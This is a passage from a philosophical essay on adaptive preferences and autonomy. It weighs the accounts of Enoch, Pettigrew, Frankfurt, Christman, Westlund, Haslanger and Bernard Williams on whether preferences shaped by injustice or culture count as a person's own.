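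The deficit comes in degrees. It is larger if the injustice was more serious, or if it shaped the preference more than other influences did. A person can also make a preference her own later. Enoch suggests that she may have to understand how injustice shaped it and then endorse it with that knowledge, but he leaves the details unsettled. One difficulty is that her motives for endorsing it may themselves be products of injustice.

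One objection is that, on a demanding view of justice, very few preferences will be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts that many may not be, and calls this sad but not implausible. It is less alarming than it sounds, because a slight injustice would only slightly reduce the respect a preference deserves. But the criterion is difficult to apply to whole cultures, since people who disagree about whether a custom is unjust will also disagree about whether its followers' preferences are their own.

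Enoch thinks the deficit affects our reasons to help people as well as our reasons to leave them alone. We often have reason to help a friend with a project we think is a bad idea, because it is his project and his life. If his wish to pursue it came from injustices against him, Enoch thinks this reason is weaker or even absent. This seems right for a friend who wants help meeting the demands of someone who has bullied him for years. But he may still need our company, and we may have other reasons to help him.

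Enoch doesn't claim that injustice is the only source of deficits in autonomy. His criterion also allows for some harmful preferences to be autonomous. He considers someone who, because of poverty and hardship, has come to settle for very little and prefer not to have more. That preference is less than autonomous if the hardship was unjust. But if the hardship was nobody's fault and the person has no wish to be different, he may be fully autonomous, even if he would be much better off wanting more.

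Enoch says he is following Terlazzo, who proposed a related view in 2016. Her account also sets no limits on what a person may prefer. Instead, a preference may be less than autonomous if the person didn't have good enough options while forming it, even though someone else could hold the same preference autonomously. Terlazzo thinks this is more respectful because it means criticizing a person's circumstances rather than her idea of a good life.

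Two imagined cases separate Terlazzo's view from Enoch's. In the first, a village suffers a long drought, and people come to prefer a life without travel or schooling. Terlazzo's view gives a reason to question their preference because they lacked good options, but Enoch's doesn't, because nobody is to blame. In the second, someone lies to the young composer about her talent, but she still has a wide choice of good careers. Enoch's view gives a reason to question her preference for philosophy, while Terlazzo's may not. Terlazzo's view seems better suited to deciding what a society should provide, and Enoch's to deciding whether someone has been manipulated or robbed of a choice.

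### When oppression teaches people something

Pettigrew argues that injustice can shape a preference without making it less autonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. People attack him in the street, the police intimidate him, and his job is insecure. He realises he can't end this by himself, so he joins a group of activists. At first he dislikes working collectively and does it only because it is his one route to a better life. Over time he comes to value it, and it becomes one of the things that give his life meaning. Even if he could now overturn the homophobia alone, he would choose to do it with the group.

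The man's preference is adaptive, since he came to value collective action because individual action couldn't succeed. It is also a direct result of oppression. Yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices are not his own.

Pettigrew's other example is a society that believes men have an innate wisdom and so never criticises or restrains them, even as children. It brings up girls much as many parents today try to bring up all their children, giving them plenty of freedom but correcting them if they are selfish, cruel or violent. As a result, the women have much sounder values than the men. Pettigrew thinks that this society treats women unjustly, but he is reluctant to conclude that their preferences lack autonomy.

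Enoch has a good answer to this example, because he denies that a preference is someone's own merely because it is good. He can say that injustice gave the women better values than the men's, and that the women are therefore less than fully autonomous in this respect. The activist is a harder case for him, because the man's preference seems to be both good and his own.

Enoch could compare the activist with the kidnapped pianist. Suppose that a flood, rather than the police, had threatened the activist's home. Unable to hold back the water alone, he would have joined his neighbours and perhaps come to value working with them in the same way. If so, it doesn't matter to his preference that the obstacle was unjust. The woman who eats last is different, because a food shortage that was nobody's fault would not by itself teach her that wives in particular should go short. Enoch could also say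 that the activist has made the preference his own, since he knows what drove him to the group and is glad that he joined it.

Both answers are plausible but leave a good deal to judgment. Under both, the activist's preference stands because of how he came to value the group, and injustice in his history is no longer enough to decide the case. Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's criterion is circular, since whether a society is oppressive may depend partly on whether its members' preferences are autonomous.

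### Attention, fear and ignorance

Pettigrew also takes up the problem in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. He accepts that the preferences we worry about usually arise from strong social pressure in an unjust society. He argues that some of these preferences can support valid consent and others can't, depending on how the pressure produced them.

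In Pettigrew's first case, you offer a visitor an ornament he has admired. You always want others to have what they want, because your family punished you whenever you sought something for yourself. You became truly unselfish to protect yourself, since someone only pretending to be unselfish might slip up and suffer for it. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without your offer or threatening you to get it.

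In the second case, you have an illness that will leave you unable to work, and you agree to an operation that might cure you or kill you. The films, lessons and political speeches you grew up with all taught that only a productive life is worth living, and you never came across another view. You are free to make up your own mind, but you lack the ideas you would need to do it. Pettigrew thinks your consent is again less than fully effective.

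Pettigrew contrasts these cases with Holt, who has never wanted children. Society stigmatises and penalises people without children, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child without wanting one. Raising the child changes Holt's mind. Games that had seemed dull and repetitive now seem a way of forming a bond, and correcting the child, which had felt like a confrontation, now feels like helping someone discover who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew believes this consent is fully effective, although unjust pressure led to it.

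The difference, he argues, is that Holt has attended closely to what the preference is about. He compares Holt with a mother-in-law in an example by the philosopher Iris Murdoch. The mother-in-law at first finds her son's wife unpolished and undignified, but after thinking about her patiently, she sees that the young woman is refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Attention like this leaves a person free to make up her own mind. Fear of punishment severely limits that freedom, and too little information leaves her without the means to use it.

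This explains why the activist's preference seems to be his own. Oppression forced him into the group, but he learned the value of collective work by doing it. The fox never gets close enough to the grapes to learn anything about them. Unlike Colburn's test for covert influence, Pettigrew's proposal can also apply to people who know that fear shaped what they want.

Two difficulties remain. First, several mechanisms can work at once, and it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed. Holt has made a large sacrifice, and people have other reasons to think well of something they gave up a great deal for. The experiments on choice suggest that this kind of self-justification has a modest effect, at least on prints and holidays, but they provide little evidence about children. Second, if Holt's new view is partly self-justification, it's unclear how much attention has to contribute before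 the consent is fully effective.

The other difficulty is that people attend to things with the ideas they already have. Over thousands of meals, the woman who eats last may have watched closely how her children grow and how pleased her husband is, and come to see serving them as a form of love. If attention were enough, her preference would count. Pettigrew can reply that she has also lacked information about other ways to live, and has reason to fear her neighbours' disapproval. But then the proposal needs a rule for people who attended closely but were also afraid or ill informed. Most customs that people grow up with will raise this problem.

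### Whether adaptation is the fault

Enoch's and Pettigrew's criteria would also apply to some preferences that are not adaptive. In a country where every woman could have a full plate if she asked, but every schoolbook taught that women need half as much food as men, a girl might grow up wanting very little. She would not have adapted to a missing option, but injustice would have shaped her preference, and her schoolbooks would have misinformed her. Her preference seems just as suspect as that of the woman who eats last, although only the woman's is adaptive.

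Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He doesn't take a stand on whether they are problematic. Many philosophers have treated adaptive preferences as a reason to revise theories of morality, personal good or political justice that give weight to what people prefer.

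The would-be composer's case supports him. She adapted as much as the woman who eats last, so if we discount only the latter's preference, the reason must be something other than adaptation, such as hunger, injustice, fear or ignorance. Adaptation may still involve an error in reasoning like the car buyer's, but the composer would be making the same error, so it can't explain why we treat the two women's preferences differently.

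Even if Dorsey is right, adaptation can still be a useful warning sign. If nearly everyone in a community prefers exactly what the community allows, an observer has good reason to ask what members know about other ways to live and what happens to those who want something else. The match alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because people's favourite option is sometimes the one they have.

The table applies each criterion to four cases, assuming that all four preferences are adaptive and not just choices of the best option left. Nussbaum's row uses the narrower definition that Terlazzo drew from her examples. Some entries are the philosophers' own judgments, and the rest come from applying their criteria to cases they don't discuss.

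| Reason to discount the preference | The fox | The composer | The woman who eats least | The activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adapted to what was available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unjust deprivation led the person to overlook a central good (Nussbaum) | No | No | Yes | No |
| It conflicts with basic flourishing and arose in bad conditions (Khader) | Only if he would starve sooner than eat grapes he could reach | No | Yes | No |
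| The person lacked good options while forming it (Terlazzo) | Perhaps, if he had nothing else to eat | No | Yes | Probably |
| Injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way (Enoch) | Only if someone wrongly took the grapes away | Only if someone lied about her talent or denied her opportunities | Yes | Apparently, unless he has made it his own |
| Unjust pressure worked through fear or ignorance (Pettigrew's essay on consent) | No | No | Yes, if fear or ignorance was the main cause | No, because he learned its value by taking part |
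| Its being adaptive is itself the fault (Dorsey rejects this) | No | No | No, but it may have another fault | No |

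## Whether reflection can judge the culture that formed it

Most of the criteria in the previous section require an observer to decide whether a person's life falls short or whether someone has wronged her. Many philosophers would rather let the person judge for herself. On their view, if the woman who eats last thinks carefully about her preference and still approves of it, the preference is her own, and nobody has to rank one way of life above another. But her community also taught her what to look for when she thinks carefully.

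### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt gave this approach its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving and hopes his wish to stay clean will win. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't side with. Another addict is delighted with his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict makes his desire his own by wanting to have it, while the force that moves the unwilling addict is in a sense not his.

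Enoch accepts that this explains some adaptive preferences. A woman who eats too little out of habit, and wishes she could bring herself to eat more, has a preference she does not endorse. Someone who encourages her to eat more is supporting what she herself wants.

But adaptation can also change what people want to want. Pettigrew shows this with the gay man whose religious community abhors his sexuality. The man's preferences might adapt like this:

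- He comes to prefer relationships with women to relationships with men, because his community does not allow him relationships with men.
- He comes to prefer being a man who has that preference, because his community has no place for a man without it.
- He comes to prefer being a man who is glad to have that preference, for the same reason, and so on upwards.

By the end his preferences agree at every level, and Frankfurt's test counts them as fully his. If the process had stopped after the first step, so that he still privately wished he could love men, the test would have shown that something was wrong. He therefore does better on the test the more thoroughly his community shapes him. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should settle where a person stands. The gay man's case gives a practical reason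 to share this doubt, because his higher-order preferences have the same kind of cause as the preference they are supposed to validate.

Even the fox does better on Frankfurt's test after he has deceived himself. Enoch notes that a fox who still wants the grapes may already wish he could stop wanting them. Once he has convinced himself that they are sour, his desires no longer conflict.

Frankfurt could accept all this. If nothing in the woman who eats last objects to eating last, there is no self whose wishes the custom overrides, so her choice is no less her own, even if it is bad for her and unjust. Enoch, who suggests this reply on Frankfurt's behalf, calls it oppression's "absolute victory" and would accept it only if there were no alternative. The reply is coherent, but it concerns whose preference this is, and gives no reason to treat her approval as evidence that the custom is good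 for her.

### Learning where the preference came from

John Christman proposed judging a preference's history from the point of view of the person who has it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether she would have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it. Her answer doesn't count if hypnosis or self-deception kept her from reflecting properly. In 2009 he revised the test to ask whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she acquired it.

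Christman's test rejects some preferences that Frankfurt's test accepts. Suppose the gay man believes he grew out of his interest in men, then learns that his parents drove away every boy he was close to and that his feelings changed in the months that followed. If the discovery horrifies him and he no longer trusts his preference for women, that preference fails Christman's test, even though his preferences had agreed at every level until then.

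He might also be grateful. He has learned that desire for men is a temptation, and that a good community protects the young from temptation. So when he discovers that his elders left him no alternative, he concludes that they did what good elders should. The facts about his past were supposed to give him a reason for doubt, but he takes them as a reason for confidence because he judges them by standards he got from that same past.

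Christman requires that a person's reflection not result from conditions that prevent her from appraising her desires properly. It is unclear how much this excludes. Nobody meets the requirement if it excludes everyone whose upbringing shaped her standards, but the grateful man meets it if it excludes only influences such as hypnosis. According to Enoch, Christman is prepared to say that a person can be autonomous under oppression, and the philosopher Suzy Killmister accepts a similar result for her own theory. Christman wants an account of autonomy that doesn't depend on any particular moral view, so he can't simply declare the man's standards bad.

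The test can also lead people to reject sound beliefs. A woman may believe that girls should eat as much as boys because a schoolteacher once humiliated her for saying otherwise. If she remembers this and rejects the belief out of anger at the teacher, her anger is understandable but has no bearing on how much girls should eat.

### Values installed overnight

Alfred Mele showed in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that two people can have the same values and the same attitude to them, while only one may be living by values of her own. Ann is a philosopher who has chosen to devote herself to her work. Her colleague Beth is just as able but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann, remove Beth's competing values and give her values like Ann's. Afterwards Beth reflects on her life, finds that hard work suits everything she cares about,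 and embraces it.

Beth passes Frankfurt's test. She may also pass Christman's, since a woman who now cares above all about her work could well be pleased to learn that someone improved her. Mele thinks Beth differs from Ann in how she got her values. Ann formed hers by using her capacity to control her own mental life. The brainwashers bypassed that capacity in Beth, and she is now practically unable to shed the values they gave her.

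This explains what is wrong when a sect breaks an adult convert through sleep deprivation and isolation. It is less useful for judging people who grew up in their culture. Beth had values before the dean interfered, so we can compare her with the person she was. A small child has few settled values and little capacity to examine them, so her family builds this capacity more than it bypasses it. The girl who will later eat last asks why women wait, gets an answer, watches her aunts and thinks it over. Enoch doubts that deeply oppressed people must have been coerced or manipulated.

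In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele later described a case in which the person has no earlier self. A goddess called Diana assembles an embryo so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, becomes thoughtful and self-controlled, and nobody ever interferes with his judgment. Mele used the case to challenge the view that we can act freely in a world where earlier events determine everything, because Ernie seems to differ from an ordinary man in such a world only in that someone planned his life.

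Brainwashers implanted Beth's values, while Ernie's developed from a zygote that the goddess Diana designed. A member of a culture is more like Ernie, except that nobody designed most customs. If Ernie's values aren't his own merely because outside causes fixed them, then nobody's values are their own in a world where outside causes fix everyone's values. If they are his own, bypassing a person's control over their own mind can't explain what is wrong with an upbringing that leaves a woman content to go hungry.

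### Being ready to answer

Andrea Westlund thinks autonomy depends on how people respond to others. She discusses the Angel in the House together with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the Deferential Wife as buying the clothes her husband prefers and inviting the guests he wants to entertain. Westlund thinks the wife governs herself only if she holds herself answerable for this way of life, meaning she is open to critical questions about it, from real or imagined critics, and willing to give reasons.

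Suppose a friend asks the Deferential Wife why her husband's wishes always come first. If she can only say that he wants it that way, and cannot say why that settles the matter, she is not governing herself. If she says that she knows what she is giving up, and explains why she thinks a marriage works better when one partner leads, she may be governing herself even though she defers to him in everything.

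This account has the advantage of not requiring any part of a person to be untouched by her culture. Westlund, in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, writes that she was never strongly tempted to think of self-government as determination by a "true" self. She regards a motive as a person's own if the person is responsible for it. Her account also adds to solitary reflection a questioner who may have learned different standards. According to Enoch, Westlund believes that this protects her account from cases of deep oppression, but he disagrees.

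One reason for doubt is that a community can teach its members how to answer sceptics. The gay man may have practised since childhood, so that he listens patiently, gives his reasons, concedes small points and seems as answerable as anyone. A long conversation might still show whether he is ready to reconsider as well as reply. If his first answer fails and he moves on to another without asking himself whether the failure matters, he is defending his position without really examining it. But he has to recognise the failure before he can ask that, and he will judge whether an answer has failed by what he has learned to count as a good one. A shy woman, or one who sees no reason to explain her marriage to a stranger, may appear less answerable than she is.

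*Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's work, argues that being answerable may be enough to make someone morally responsible without making her autonomous. It calls the underlying problem an "agency dilemma". Bad circumstances seem to undermine a person's autonomy, but telling her so seems to ignore her agency and disrespect what she values. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, addresses the same conflict and turns to dialogue when a person's experience of her own autonomy differs from what observers conclude. Separating responsibility from autonomy makes it less insulting to question someone's autonomy. The woman who eats last can be a capable adult who is fully responsible for what she does, even if her community had too much influence on what she wants.

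### The argument that approval shows nothing

The grateful man and the practised debater both pass because they reflect with standards that their community gave them. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. The culture supplied the standards by which its members judge what is good, fair and reasonable.
2. A member who reflects on the culture has to use these standards, because she has no others.
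3. Cultures teach standards that favour their own practices.
4. So a member who reflects on her culture will approve of it, whether or not it serves her well.
5. If she would approve in either case, her approval can't help anyone tell which case is the real one.
6. So her approval shows nothing about whether the culture serves her well.

Doubt about whether reflection can judge the culture that formed it is one form of a very old worry. In the sixth century BC, Xenophanes remarked that Thracians imagine gods with blue eyes and red hair, and that horses would draw gods like horses if they could draw. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan calls the worry "genealogical anxiety", the suspicion that the accidental origins of our ideas discredit them.

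The usual reply is that if inherited standards can't justify approving of a custom, they can't justify condemning it either. A woman in the same village who condemns the custom learned what "unfair" means from her parents, just as her neighbours did. The visitor inherited his standards too, so nobody can use this argument to dismiss the wives' approval and then rely on the judgment of a reformer or a foreigner. Even the argument's fifth step depends on an idea about evidence that the sceptic learned from someone.

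The sceptic may accept that nobody can judge any culture. This is consistent, but adaptive preferences interested us because we worried that the woman might be going without something good and not notice. If nobody can tell what is good for her, nobody can have grounds for that worry.

Or the sceptic may defend the internal critic by arguing that her upbringing can't explain her verdict, because the verdict goes against it. This is partly right, although families and sects can also raise children to oppose the society around them. But if the critic reached her verdict by reflecting with standards she learned in the village, then reflection there doesn't always end in approval. In that case the fourth step is false, and the sceptic can't keep both the critic and the argument.

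The sceptic wrongly assumes that people who learn their standards from a culture also learn to approve of everything in it. A school may teach arithmetic and also hand out an answer sheet that contains errors, and its pupils can find the errors with the arithmetic they learned there. They could not do so if the school had altered the arithmetic to match the answer sheet. A culture may likewise shape people's standards to fit some of its customs but not others. So the sceptic can conclude only that when people learned the standards they use to judge a custom from the custom itself, their approval is poor evidence that it is good.

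### Correcting one inherited standard with another

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. People can reflect on their culture in the same way, judging one part of it while relying on the rest.

Suppose the woman who eats last has learned that women eat after men, and also that a mother must not let her child weaken while there is food in the house. Her daughter falls ill, and the midwife says the girl isn't eating enough. The two rules now conflict. If the woman is surer of her duty to her child, she will start to feed her daughter earlier. She may then ask why this should stop when the girl marries, and eventually why she shouldn't eat earlier too. She has used one inherited rule to correct another, without having to doubt everything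 she learned.

She may not resolve the conflict this way. If her community has taught her that the order of eating is sacred, she may be surer of that and decide that the illness is a test of patience. Piecemeal reflection therefore works best on the rules that a community has protected least from doubt.

In *Culture and Critique*, Sally Haslanger (2017) defines culture as a set of social meanings that shapes and filters how people think and act. She calls such a set an ideology when it keeps people from seeing what is valuable or organises them in unjust ways. Occidental College quotes her as asking how, if ideology shapes our thinking, we can gain the moral knowledge we need to criticise the culture that causes the injustice. Stahl (2014), discussing her work in *Criticizing Social Reality from Within*, observes that racism and sexism are present in the categories with which people understand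 themselves as well as in what they do.

"Good wife" is a category of this kind. In the woman's village, it may be true that a wife who eats little is a good wife, in the sense that this is what the neighbours mean by the words and how they treat her. Haslanger's earlier paper *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!* raises the possibility that a shared belief can accurately describe a reality it helped to create, and that the reality is what is wrong. More information about the village won't show the woman that her belief is false. She would have to ask whether the village's idea of a good wife is worth having, and what she learned about good wives won't help her answer that.

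In her essay for the journal Glass Bead, Haslanger argues that culture shapes even the body, and that critics neither can nor should look for a neutral ground. If she is right, hunger may not provide one, though it seems independent of culture. The infibulated Sudanese women who thought their urination normal illustrate her point, since they judged their bodies by what was usual around them. Their condition was still harmful, as malnutrition is. People's bodies can therefore give them evidence against a custom, but they may need some way to compare their bodies with others' before they recognise it.

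Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, describes how such recognition can come about. She starts from a dilemma that critical theorists such as Axel Honneth have discussed. Critics who bring in outside values risk paternalism, but those who use only local values may not be able to break the ideology's hold. Robin Celikates suggests that critics should clear away whatever stops people from questioning their society and leave the answers to them. Haslanger agrees that this is needed but thinks that members can also reach moral conclusions of their own. She rejects the division between theorists and deluded participants because the critics are often participants themselves.

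Her main example is consciousness raising, which feminist groups made well known around 1970. It often begins when someone feels unwilling to go along with a practice but cannot explain why. This person compares her experience with that of others in the same position to find out whether she is at fault, whether she has met one unpleasant individual, or whether the practice affects all of them this way. The group then looks for an explanation, sometimes inventing words for it, and tests it against evidence from outside the group. It makes a moral claim against the practice only after this testing.

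Haslanger describes a group of Black women in the United States who began meeting in 1974 and later became the Combahee River Collective. They discovered that each of them had been thought ugly because people thought her clever, which they called being "smart-ugly". As long as each woman knew only her own case, she could take the judgment as a fact about her looks. Once they compared experiences, they had evidence of a pattern, although they hadn't yet adopted any new moral principle.

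In another of her cases, from 2019, girls at an American high school learned that boys had circulated a list rating their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. About forty girls went to the school's office to protest that this was not enough, and several spoke about harassment at a long meeting the school then held. The boy who made the list said afterwards that it hadn't seemed so terrible in a place where people normally talk like that. The girls and boys had grown up in the same culture, but the girls who first complained had learned from the #MeToo movement, which was part of that culture too.

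This supports Haslanger's view that a society is not a single system. Everyone moves between settings such as home, work, school and worship, and what people learn in one may clash with what they do in another. She thinks members can draw on these tensions to criticise their society. She also thinks that reasoning only from a narrow set of moral judgments and supposedly uncontroversial facts will favour existing arrangements, because ideology influences what looks uncontroversial. In the village, "men need much more food" might pass for such a fact, and a remark from the midwife could do more to change the custom than a lot of moral reflection.

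One weak point in consciousness raising is how it starts. Haslanger quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who says that a refusal to be subordinate has its roots somewhere in every human being. If so, no real community quite produces someone like Pettigrew's man, whose preferences agree at every level. If some people feel no such refusal, they have no complaint to bring to a group, and consciousness raising would have to reach them through people who do have one.

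The other weak point is that a new way of seeing the world can be false. Haslanger mentions opponents of vaccination and neo-Nazis, who also feel that their new outlook explains their troubles. She would reject their demands because they rest on false factual claims. But she allows that evidence can't refute every misguided claim, and she admits that her argument is seriously incomplete without criteria for objectivity. Her procedure makes some criticisms more credible than others, but it doesn't show that customs no one has yet thought to question are acceptable.

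### A society that fits its members perfectly

Piecemeal criticism depends on some kind of conflict, and Pettigrew imagines a society without one. The roles open to women there involve caring for others, while the roles open to men reward pursuing their own interests. As people adapt, the women become somewhat more altruistic than they would otherwise have been and the men somewhat more self-centred, but neither to an extreme, so their preferences are not irrational or bad. Everyone then gets a role that satisfies the preferences the society produced.

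Pettigrew uses this society against Enoch's criterion, on which a preference is less than autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it. To apply the criterion, we need to know whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew suggests that this depends partly on whether its members get what they want, leaving aside preferences that are adaptive in the bad way. So we need to know whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way, and for that Enoch sends us back to the question of injustice. Two descriptions of the society are equally consistent:

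- The society is oppressive. Its members' preferences are therefore less than autonomous, and satisfying them does nothing to justify it.
- The society is not oppressive. Its members' preferences are therefore their own, and satisfying them counts in its favour.

The sentence "This sentence is true" has a similar defect. If we suppose it is true, it is true, and if we suppose it is false, it is false, and nothing else decides the matter. Pettigrew stresses that there may be no fact about whether the society is oppressive, rather than a fact we lack the information to discover. Enoch had criticised theories like Frankfurt's because harmony within a person may come from very deep oppression or from none. Pettigrew replies that harmony between a society and its members raises the same difficulty for Enoch.

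Enoch anticipated part of this objection. He says that the injustice that makes a preference less autonomous can't be that same assault on the person's autonomy, or the account would be viciously circular. It may be an earlier violation, including an earlier violation of her autonomy. He also defines unjust conditions as those that violate a person's rights or entitlements, and people can have rights to things they don't want. If every girl is entitled to a choice of roles, the society wrongs its girls by reserving self-interested careers for boys, even if no woman later regrets it. The account then avoids circularity because we can identify the injustice without asking whether anyone's preferences are autonomous.

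Pettigrew could answer that consent affects whether restrictions are wrong. A convent restricts its members' lives far more than his imagined society does, and we don't think it wrongs nuns who freely chose to enter. But to know whether the women in his society have freely accepted their roles, we would have to know whether their preferences are autonomous, so the argument is circular again. Enoch's best response is that a nun chooses the convent as an adult, while the society limits girls' options before they are able to accept or refuse anything. This works if we can say what adults owe children. Every upbringing closes off some possibilities, so Enoch would have to claim that a good upbringing leaves certain choices open, and people brought up in the imagined society might well dispute that.

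Another response is to look at who benefits. Haslanger cites the political theorist Danielle Allen, who argues that members of any democracy must sometimes give things up for others, and that the burden should not always fall on the same people. In Pettigrew's society, women do most of the caring and men receive most of it, generation after generation. This looks unfair whatever anyone prefers. A defender of the society could reply that women who enjoy caring are giving nothing up. But if their enjoyment cancels the burden, a society could make any division of labour fair by teaching the burdened side to enjoy it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to judge fairness by something besides satisfaction.

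Enoch could also concede that his criterion gives no answer for a perfectly fitted society but still use it for real ones. He points out that we can often rely on clear cases of injustice without a complete theory of it. The village where women eat last penalises women who refuse, which would be unnecessary if every woman had come to want what the custom requires. Penalties are a sign that the fit is imperfect and some members would choose differently if they could. They are a less useful sign after several generations, when they may have fallen out of use because the women's own preferences now support the custom, or because nobody remembers a woman who tried to refuse.

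## How far approval is independent of what it approves

The sceptic was right that people's approval of a custom is weak evidence for it when the custom itself produced that approval. The best-known principle of this kind comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who was writing about power rather than custom.

### The critical theory principle

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) looked for a way to criticise unequal societies without simply holding them to liberal values. He accepted that what counts as an advantage depends partly on local understandings, and he denied that a false justification is enough to make a hierarchy unjust. In a society with religious ranks, everyone may believe the same false story about the world, and no one need be treating anyone else unjustly. But if people stopped believing the story and the ranks remained, the arrangement might well be unjust,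 and it would plainly be unjust if some people had to keep the others in place by force.

Williams was interested in societies where people accept the story but force already lies behind their acceptance. His principle applies when:

- one party in a society has more power than another;
- there is a story that people take to justify this, which the stronger party at least professes and the weaker party generally accepts;
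- the basic cause of the weaker party's acceptance is the stronger party's power.

In that case, the weaker party's acceptance does not justify the arrangement, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. Williams thought this rested on the universal principle that coercion alone can't make anything legitimate.

Williams had in mind large groups such as classes, and he singled out the two genders as a notable example. In the village where wives eat last, the story might be that men need more food and that good wives give it up gladly. The wives accept this story, and to apply the principle we have to find out whether they accept it because of their husbands' power. Some of them may grumble, but Williams counts people as accepting a story even if they complain a good deal, as long as they bring up their children to believe it.

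The husbands may believe it too. Williams thought the principle was hardly needed for rulers who spread a religion they privately think is nonsense, because the coercion is blatant. He found the principle more interesting when the strong and the weak share the belief.

Williams's posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) puts the principle more briefly: acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power it supposedly justifies. He called the principle sound but said it was hard to decide what "produced by" means. He considered justifications for disadvantaging people by race or gender an easy case, because they are false or irrelevant by everyone's standards and it is clear why the people who benefit believe them.

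### Learning how one came to accept something

One way to test whether power produced someone's acceptance is to ask whether they would still have accepted the same things if that power had never existed. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, objects that this question has no clear answer. Suppose a state's schools taught a citizen to support it. In some imaginable lives without that schooling she opposes the state, and in others she supports it anyway. It is unclear which of these lives we should use for the test, and Newey suspects that people choose between them according to the politics they already have. He also points out that schools may compel children to learn Boyle's law about gases, and this does not make it a mistake to believe the law.

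Williams also proposed asking whether people would go on accepting the arrangement if they understood how they came to accept it, a question that doesn't depend on imagining another life. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), Williams wanted to start from the beliefs of the disadvantaged and imagine them asking a series of questions about their own situation. He thought that if a woman discovers she accepts a moral claim solely because someone's power led her to, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

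The philosopher Raymond Geuss gave a similar account in 1981, in a study of the Frankfurt School, the German social theorists who developed critical theory. As Aytac describes it, a belief is "reflectively unacceptable" to people if it would not survive proper reflection on their part, and they then have no genuine reason to hold it. The critic doesn't need outside moral standards, because the problem with the belief is that power has distorted their reflection.

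Geuss's idea covers more than Williams's principle. Williams objected to one error, in which people accept a power because that same power taught them to, and he was fairly tolerant of other lapses in reasoning. Suppose the woman's upbringing has also made her believe, for no good reason, that a widow's glance spoils milk. She might give up this belief on reflection, and Geuss could then call it reflectively unacceptable. But the belief does nothing to justify her husband's position, so Williams's principle would not apply to it.

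Both accounts have to deal with people who learn how they came to their views and are pleased. The gay man who is grateful to his elders understands how he came to his views and still holds them. But Williams also wanted to know whether people can assess their instructors independently of what those instructors taught them. The man judges his elders only by standards they gave him. Aytac compares this to what epistemologists call circularity, in which someone relies on a source to establish that the source is reliable, as when someone decides that a stranger is honest because he says so.

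So the man could pass Christman's test even if his only reasons for trusting his elders came from them. The elders may still be right, just as the stranger may be honest.

### A test of domination or a test of belief

Williams was a realist in political philosophy. Realists hold that political standards should come from the nature of politics and not from a prior morality. Williams argued that politics begins when people who hold power offer their subjects a justification instead of simply overpowering them. The Spartans offered none to the Helots, whom they enslaved and openly declared war on. On this view, a state is legitimate only if it can give each subject an acceptable justification of its power. The critical theory principle is meant to exclude justifications that people accept only because of the state's influence on them.

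Aytac objects that the principle does not follow from this view of politics. The principle is a standard for judging how people form beliefs, and people can form beliefs badly without anyone dominating them. In his example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders, and the rest of the population, the insiders, come to feel that they and the ruler belong together. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is trivial, so the insiders' loyalty may be strong enough to make them accept whatever the ruler says in his own defence. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's use of power produced it, but he used that power against the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a woman who feels safer, and perhaps becomes careless, after a police officer arrests a violent man in her neighbourhood. The officer's use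 of power has influenced her without coercing her.

Someone might reply that the ruler has harmed the insiders by depriving them of clear judgment. Aytac answers that the ruler shares their identity and is probably just as biased, so he has not kept for himself anything he took from them. Aytac proposes adding the condition that acceptance is worthless only if the ruler also exercised the power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it. This would still rule out acceptance produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools or by censorship, which leaves the ruler knowing things his subjects can't find out.

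The added condition makes sense for judging whether a state dominates its subjects, but it doesn't help us judge whether their approval is good evidence. Even without being coerced, the insiders would approve of a bad ruler as warmly as a good one, so long as he was one of them. Aytac's objection therefore weakens the principle as part of Williams's theory of the state, but gives us a reason to look beyond coercion when we weigh what people say about their own culture.

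Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, treats the principle openly as a standard for beliefs. Political scientists, in a tradition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, study legitimacy by investigating whether people believe their government is legitimate, or whether its policies match what people want. Rossi argues that a match alone gives people no reason to support their rulers, because the rulers may have shaped what people want. He proposes first filtering out support that depends on beliefs that the power structure produced in its own favour.

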